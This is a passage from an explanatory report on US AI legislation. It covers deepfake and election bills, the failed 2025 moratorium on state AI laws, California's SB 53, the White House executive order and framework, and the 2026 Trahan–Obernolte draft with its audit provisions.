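Free speech concerns seem to explain only part of the difference in results. Political speech gets the strongest protection under the First Amendment, while hardly anyone wants to defend fake pornography of real people, which fits what Fischer said in the Senate. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act also raised speech concerns, even among people who supported its aims. It passed anyway, probably because the disputed removal rule was in the same bill as criminal penalties that nearly everyone wanted. The election ban had no similarly popular provision alongside it, and Republicans objected to the ban itself.

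Members of Congress also had personal reasons to care about sexual deepfakes. The American Sunlight Project, a think tank, found more than 35,000 mentions of nonconsensual intimate images depicting 26 members, The Independent reported. That may have made the harm vivid, but it can't explain the difference on its own, because members are also the most likely victims of a fake campaign video. The choice of sponsor can't explain it either, since Klobuchar led both efforts. Nor can existing state laws, since Texas had a law on deepfake pornography by 2023 and Congress still saw a need for a federal one.

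Powerful supporters are a better explanation. Melania Trump's backing was crucial to passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Axios (2025), and House leaders had made the bill a priority. The DEFIANCE Act deals with the same harm and also passed the Senate without objection, but it has waited in the House for more than ten months. In May 2025 an advocate for that bill told Axios that the first lady was not involved in it at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue and has a much more polarizing lead sponsor in the House.

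The election bills had a further handicap because they would have changed the campaign rules for the people voting on them, less than six months before an election. Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) also cites disagreement among congressional leaders about how to regulate AI at all as an obstacle. Either problem would have made it hard to find floor time for the bills.

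### Disclosure by AI companies

All these bills deal with how people use AI, and most of the duties they impose fall on users and platforms. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act was instead aimed at the companies that supply the models. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced it in December 2023.

The bill would have required the FTC to write and enforce rules on what these companies must disclose to the commission and the public, including the sources of a model's training data, the model's limitations, and the computing power used to train it. This was a far lighter measure than the Blumenthal–Hawley license because no company would have needed permission to release a model. Companies facing copyright claims could still have found the rules unwelcome, since they had good reason to keep their data sources private. An illustrator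 who suspected that a company had trained an image generator on her work, for example, could have started by checking the disclosed sources.

The 2023 bill would have covered a company if its foundation model produced more than 100,000 outputs a month or had more than 30,000 monthly users. A start-up whose own model wrote ten letters a month for each of 12,000 people would have had to disclose, because its 120,000 letters would have met the first test even though it had too few users to meet the second. A university laboratory whose model answered 20,000 questions a month for 500 researchers would have met neither test.

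Both tests measure how much people use a model, which is a reasonable way to find the products that affect the most consumers but a much worse way to find dangerous models. A developer could train a very capable model and give it to a few hundred customers who used it sparingly, without having to disclose anything to the public. The tests are also hard to apply to open-source models, because people can run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't count users or outputs.

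The 2023 bill expired with that Congress. House members introduced a new version, H.R. 8094, in 2026, but it had not become law by August, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted measure on Steptoe's list of AI bills. By then, the broader drafts of a national AI law also covered disclosure. In July, House members took requirements for audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models out of one of those drafts and introduced them as a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Audits would go further than publication because someone other than the developer would check what it had done.

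## 2025 and 2026: the attempt to block state AI laws and the drafts of a national standard

By 2025 the states had passed many of the AI rules that Congress had not, and House Republicans tried to suspend them. Early on May 22 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without imposing any duties on AI companies. In *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) wrote that the moratorium would be one of the most significant federal actions on technology policy in decades if it became law.

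They called the bill's fate in the Senate "deeply uncertain" because they expected Democrats to challenge the moratorium under the Byrd rule and some Republicans already opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had told a hearing the day before that her state's ELVIS Act protected artists from deepfakes, and that Congress could not suspend such laws until it had passed one of its own. Hawley had also objected, according to Punchbowl News, which they cited.

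### What the moratorium would have barred

The ban covered states, cities and counties, and it applied to laws already in force. The committee-stage text quoted in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models and systems. A program that scores loan applicants might well count as an automated decision system, even if it works nothing like a chatbot.

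Shortly before the vote, the House Rules Committee exempted any law that "carries a criminal penalty" from the proposed block on state AI laws. A state could still have prosecuted deepfake fraud, but it could not have enforced a purely civil law against biased hiring software. The exemption would also have given state legislatures a reason to attach criminal penalties to any AI rule they wanted to keep.

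House Republicans had attached the ban to money for the Commerce Department's computer systems, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, explained how this might satisfy the Byrd rule. Under this argument, if conflicting state laws slowed the spread of commercial AI, the department would find it harder to buy, so suspending those laws would help the government spend its money well. Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to find this contrived, and it is a stretch, because an Illinois rule on job interviews does little to stop the Commerce Department from buying software.

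In *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (2025), Lima-Strong examined the laws that states could lose. The ratings came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that gave Tech Policy Press its research in advance. Lima-Strong disclosed that the group opposed the moratorium and named two of its funders.

The group thought the moratorium would "likely" block Colorado's AI Act, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It said the same of a Utah law that requires telling consumers when they are dealing with some kinds of generative AI, and of two Illinois laws on AI in hiring. It was less sure about privacy laws in Texas and Maine, New York's restrictions on "addictive" social media feeds, and the ELVIS Act. Rules for state agencies' own use of AI would probably have survived, because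 the House had limited the moratorium to AI that had entered interstate commerce.

The group opposed the moratorium, so it had an interest in making the list of threatened laws long. It also listed a Virginia law that criminalizes some uses of synthetic media as one the ban could "possibly" reach, though the exemption for criminal penalties would seem to protect it. But Lima-Strong also reported that legal experts found the text's reach very uncertain. That uncertainty would itself have hurt the states, because a company facing a state lawsuit could have argued for years about whether the moratorium applied.

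### A patchwork or nothing

Supporters of the moratorium said a company selling AI across the country should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a moratorium in 2024. He told a House subcommittee that "costly, contradictory regulation" would hurt small innovators most. Cruz cited the precedent of a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which he credited with helping online commerce grow.

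The argument is strongest for a small company whose product falls under several states' laws. A start-up selling hiring software in Colorado and Illinois would have to meet Colorado's duty of care and Illinois' ban on discriminatory uses, and might need a lawyer for each. The argument is weaker for rules that apply only to the largest developers, who can afford lawyers. Cruz's precedent is also only loosely comparable, because suspending a tax costs a state money, while suspending a safety rule can leave an injured person with no remedy.

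Thierer replied to that last point that older laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive business practices would still apply to AI. They would cover a good deal. For example, a rejected job applicant in Illinois could still have brought an ordinary discrimination claim. But the state could not have made the employer tell her that AI had evaluated her video interview, and without that notice she might never suspect that she had a claim.

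Opponents mainly replied that Congress would leave nothing in place of the state laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media and privacy, and predicted "a decade-long regulatory vacuum". Representative Jay Obernolte, who supported the moratorium, agreed that AI needed rules but thought Congress should write them. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," he said.

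The two sides disagreed largely about what Congress would do during the moratorium. Congress's record over the previous two years supported Bauer-Kahan's view. The moratorium would also have removed much of the industry's reason to want a federal law, since companies that no longer had to follow state rules could wait. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed his state's AI Act, supported a pause but preferred one of two to four years. A shorter pause would have put more pressure on Congress, but it could also have expired without a federal law, and the state rules would then have returned.

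### The Senate changes the terms

On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, released a different version. States could go on enforcing their AI laws, but those that did would lose federal broadband subsidies. Lima-Strong judged that the closer link to federal spending made the provision more likely to survive the Byrd rule. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate* that the parliamentarian let it stay on June 21, which meant it needed only a simple majority.

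Republicans had 53 seats, so they could lose three votes and still win with the vice president breaking the tie, but even getting 50 votes was difficult. Senators narrowed the moratorium to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). The choice would have been easy for a state with few AI laws, but California would have had to weigh its share of the money against several laws it had fought over for years.

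Cruz also negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Cantwell said the deal did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported. Blackburn then abandoned it. She said the wording could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that states had to keep their powers until Congress passed laws on children's online safety and privacy.

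She and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate approved it 99 to 1 on July 1. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* that only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

The tally makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Cruz had championed it for two months, but once the deal collapsed he urged his colleagues to remove it and was one of the 99 senators who voted to do so. Other supporters probably did the same because they could see they had lost. The vote shows that Cruz could not find 50 senators for any version he offered, but it doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

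### Lima-Strong's reporting after the defeat

Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan. In *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), Lima-Strong pointed to an instruction for agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI-related money. He interpreted this as "a soft moratorium", though the plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Nobody had defined "prudent", so a state could not know in advance which of its laws might lose it a grant. He predicted dozens or even hundreds of disputes between states and federal agencies.

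States kept passing AI laws. On September 29, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which Lima-Strong explained the next day in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their own safety plan, or framework, showing how they test their most advanced models for catastrophic risks and respond to serious incidents. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and they may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

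SB 53 does not require the state's permission to release a model. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which as first written would have required developers to determine before release that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, supported SB 53. Meta and OpenAI responded politely but had not championed it. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, and said that talks with the House and Senate about a federal standard were encouraging. Lima-Strong wrote that McCune "appeared" to be hinting that Congress might override the law.

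He also traveled to Sacramento to cover two competing bills on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (2025) described intense lobbying over the bills and disclosed a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Newsom eventually sided with the industry, according to Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. The outcome showed that companies could also win at the state level, although they had to do so in each state separately.

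In Washington, Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the idea behind their 2023 licensing proposal. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced the day Newsom signed SB 53, would have created an Energy Department program to test the most advanced systems. A developer that released such a system without taking part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. A month later they introduced the GUARD Act, which would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors.

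Republican leaders were more interested in reviving the moratorium. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in November that the House was considering adding it to the annual defense bill. Lima-Strong explained in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (2025) that the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so the moratorium's supporters would have to win over Democrats as well as the Republicans who had rejected it in July. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill" and promised to block it.

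In the same article, Lima-Strong explained why the fight kept coming back. States had passed hundreds of AI-related laws, he wrote, while Congress had been "largely dormant", so the states were setting the country's rules by default. He contrasted this with data privacy, where Republicans and some Democrats had long wanted a federal standard to override state laws. AI had no federal standard that could override them, and he saw little prospect of one soon.

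On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and said Republicans were looking for other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

### An order and a framework from the White House

Nine days later, on December 11, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order. The order could not override state laws, so it discouraged them through federal agencies and conditions on funding. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) advised businesses to keep complying with the state laws that applied to them. A hiring software company in Illinois, for example, still had the same duties but was less certain how long they would last.

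The order also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a law that would preempt state AI rules. An earlier draft had leaked and drawn objections from members of both parties, and the final version added limits to that request, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

The White House released a framework for such a law on March 20, 2026, which Ben Lennett covered for Tech Policy Press in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). The framework combined sweeping preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and people worried about energy costs. The moratorium had included no such protections in return for suspending state laws. Blackburn was leading one of the efforts to turn these ideas into legislation, consistent with her call in July for federal protections first.

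The framework offered much less on the models themselves. It opposed creating a federal body to write AI rules. It also appeared to tell states not to hold developers responsible when other people used their products unlawfully, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). A state could punish a fraudster who used a chatbot to write fake bank letters, but perhaps not the chatbot's developer. House Republican leaders said they looked forward to working with Democrats on a national law. The same day, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

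Some Republicans in the states were wary too. In *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told Michigan Public that she disliked a patchwork of state laws and would welcome strong federal legislation, but wanted states to keep their power to pass laws until it existed.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, came closer to meeting that condition. A year earlier, Obernolte had defended the moratorium in committee, while Trahan had told a hearing that it would benefit "Big Tech CEOs" and do nothing for families who had begged Congress to act.

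Their draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have to undergo outside audits and report serious incidents. The draft would probably override SB 53, because most of that law's duties fall on developers. The Illinois hiring laws would be much more likely to survive, because they deal with how employers use AI. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended both kinds of law.

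The draft would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent by law. The center is a Commerce Department office that tests models with developers who volunteer, and it would get $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. These provisions would have conflicted with the White House's position in March, but Trump had since changed his position on the oversight of foundation models. His administration had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and lifted them around the start of July, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

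After the Senate vote, LawAI, a legal research group, had predicted this kind of bargain, arguing that any new moratorium would need real federal AI policy attached to have a realistic chance. Lawmakers later wrote proposals along these lines, though attaching federal policy did not guarantee that they would pass.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, said that aggressive audits and data-sharing under the draft could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AI safety groups favored the audits. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the rules would be "just words on paper" unless the government hired people to enforce them. A shortage of federal enforcers would be a serious problem because the bill would take enforcement away from states, so California's officials could no longer step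 in.

In an open letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), state legislators attacked the preemption itself, saying social media had already shown what happens when Silicon Valley writes its own rules. Other opponents argued that state lawmakers see harm to their constituents sooner than Congress does. Three years is also a long time in AI, and a weak audit system could do damage well before the states regained their powers.

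One possible compromise is a federal minimum that states may exceed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model. A federal minimum would address much of the states' objection, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which they want preemption to end.

### The autumn of 2026

Trahan and Obernolte had said their text was not "a final product", as Tech Policy Press noted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). As a discussion draft, it could not go to the full House. House members introduced the separate bill on audits and transparency in July. A Senate bill on AI safety and another bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, followed in September, with only a few months of the Congress left.

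In 2025, the moratorium passed a House committee and the full House within two weeks of its release, largely on Republican votes. Democrats will control the House from January, with Hakeem Jeffries expected to become Speaker, according to Lenhart. Anyone who wants preemption in 2027 will therefore have to negotiate with the party that mostly opposed it in 2025.

Meanwhile the White House turned to voluntary promises. On September 29 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. When Trump signed the December order, he said he would have preferred "SI", for "Supreme Intelligence", Hendrix reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*.

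On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore start something like the audits in the Trahan–Obernolte draft without waiting for Congress. But the accord is voluntary, and it leaves SB 53 and every other state law in force.
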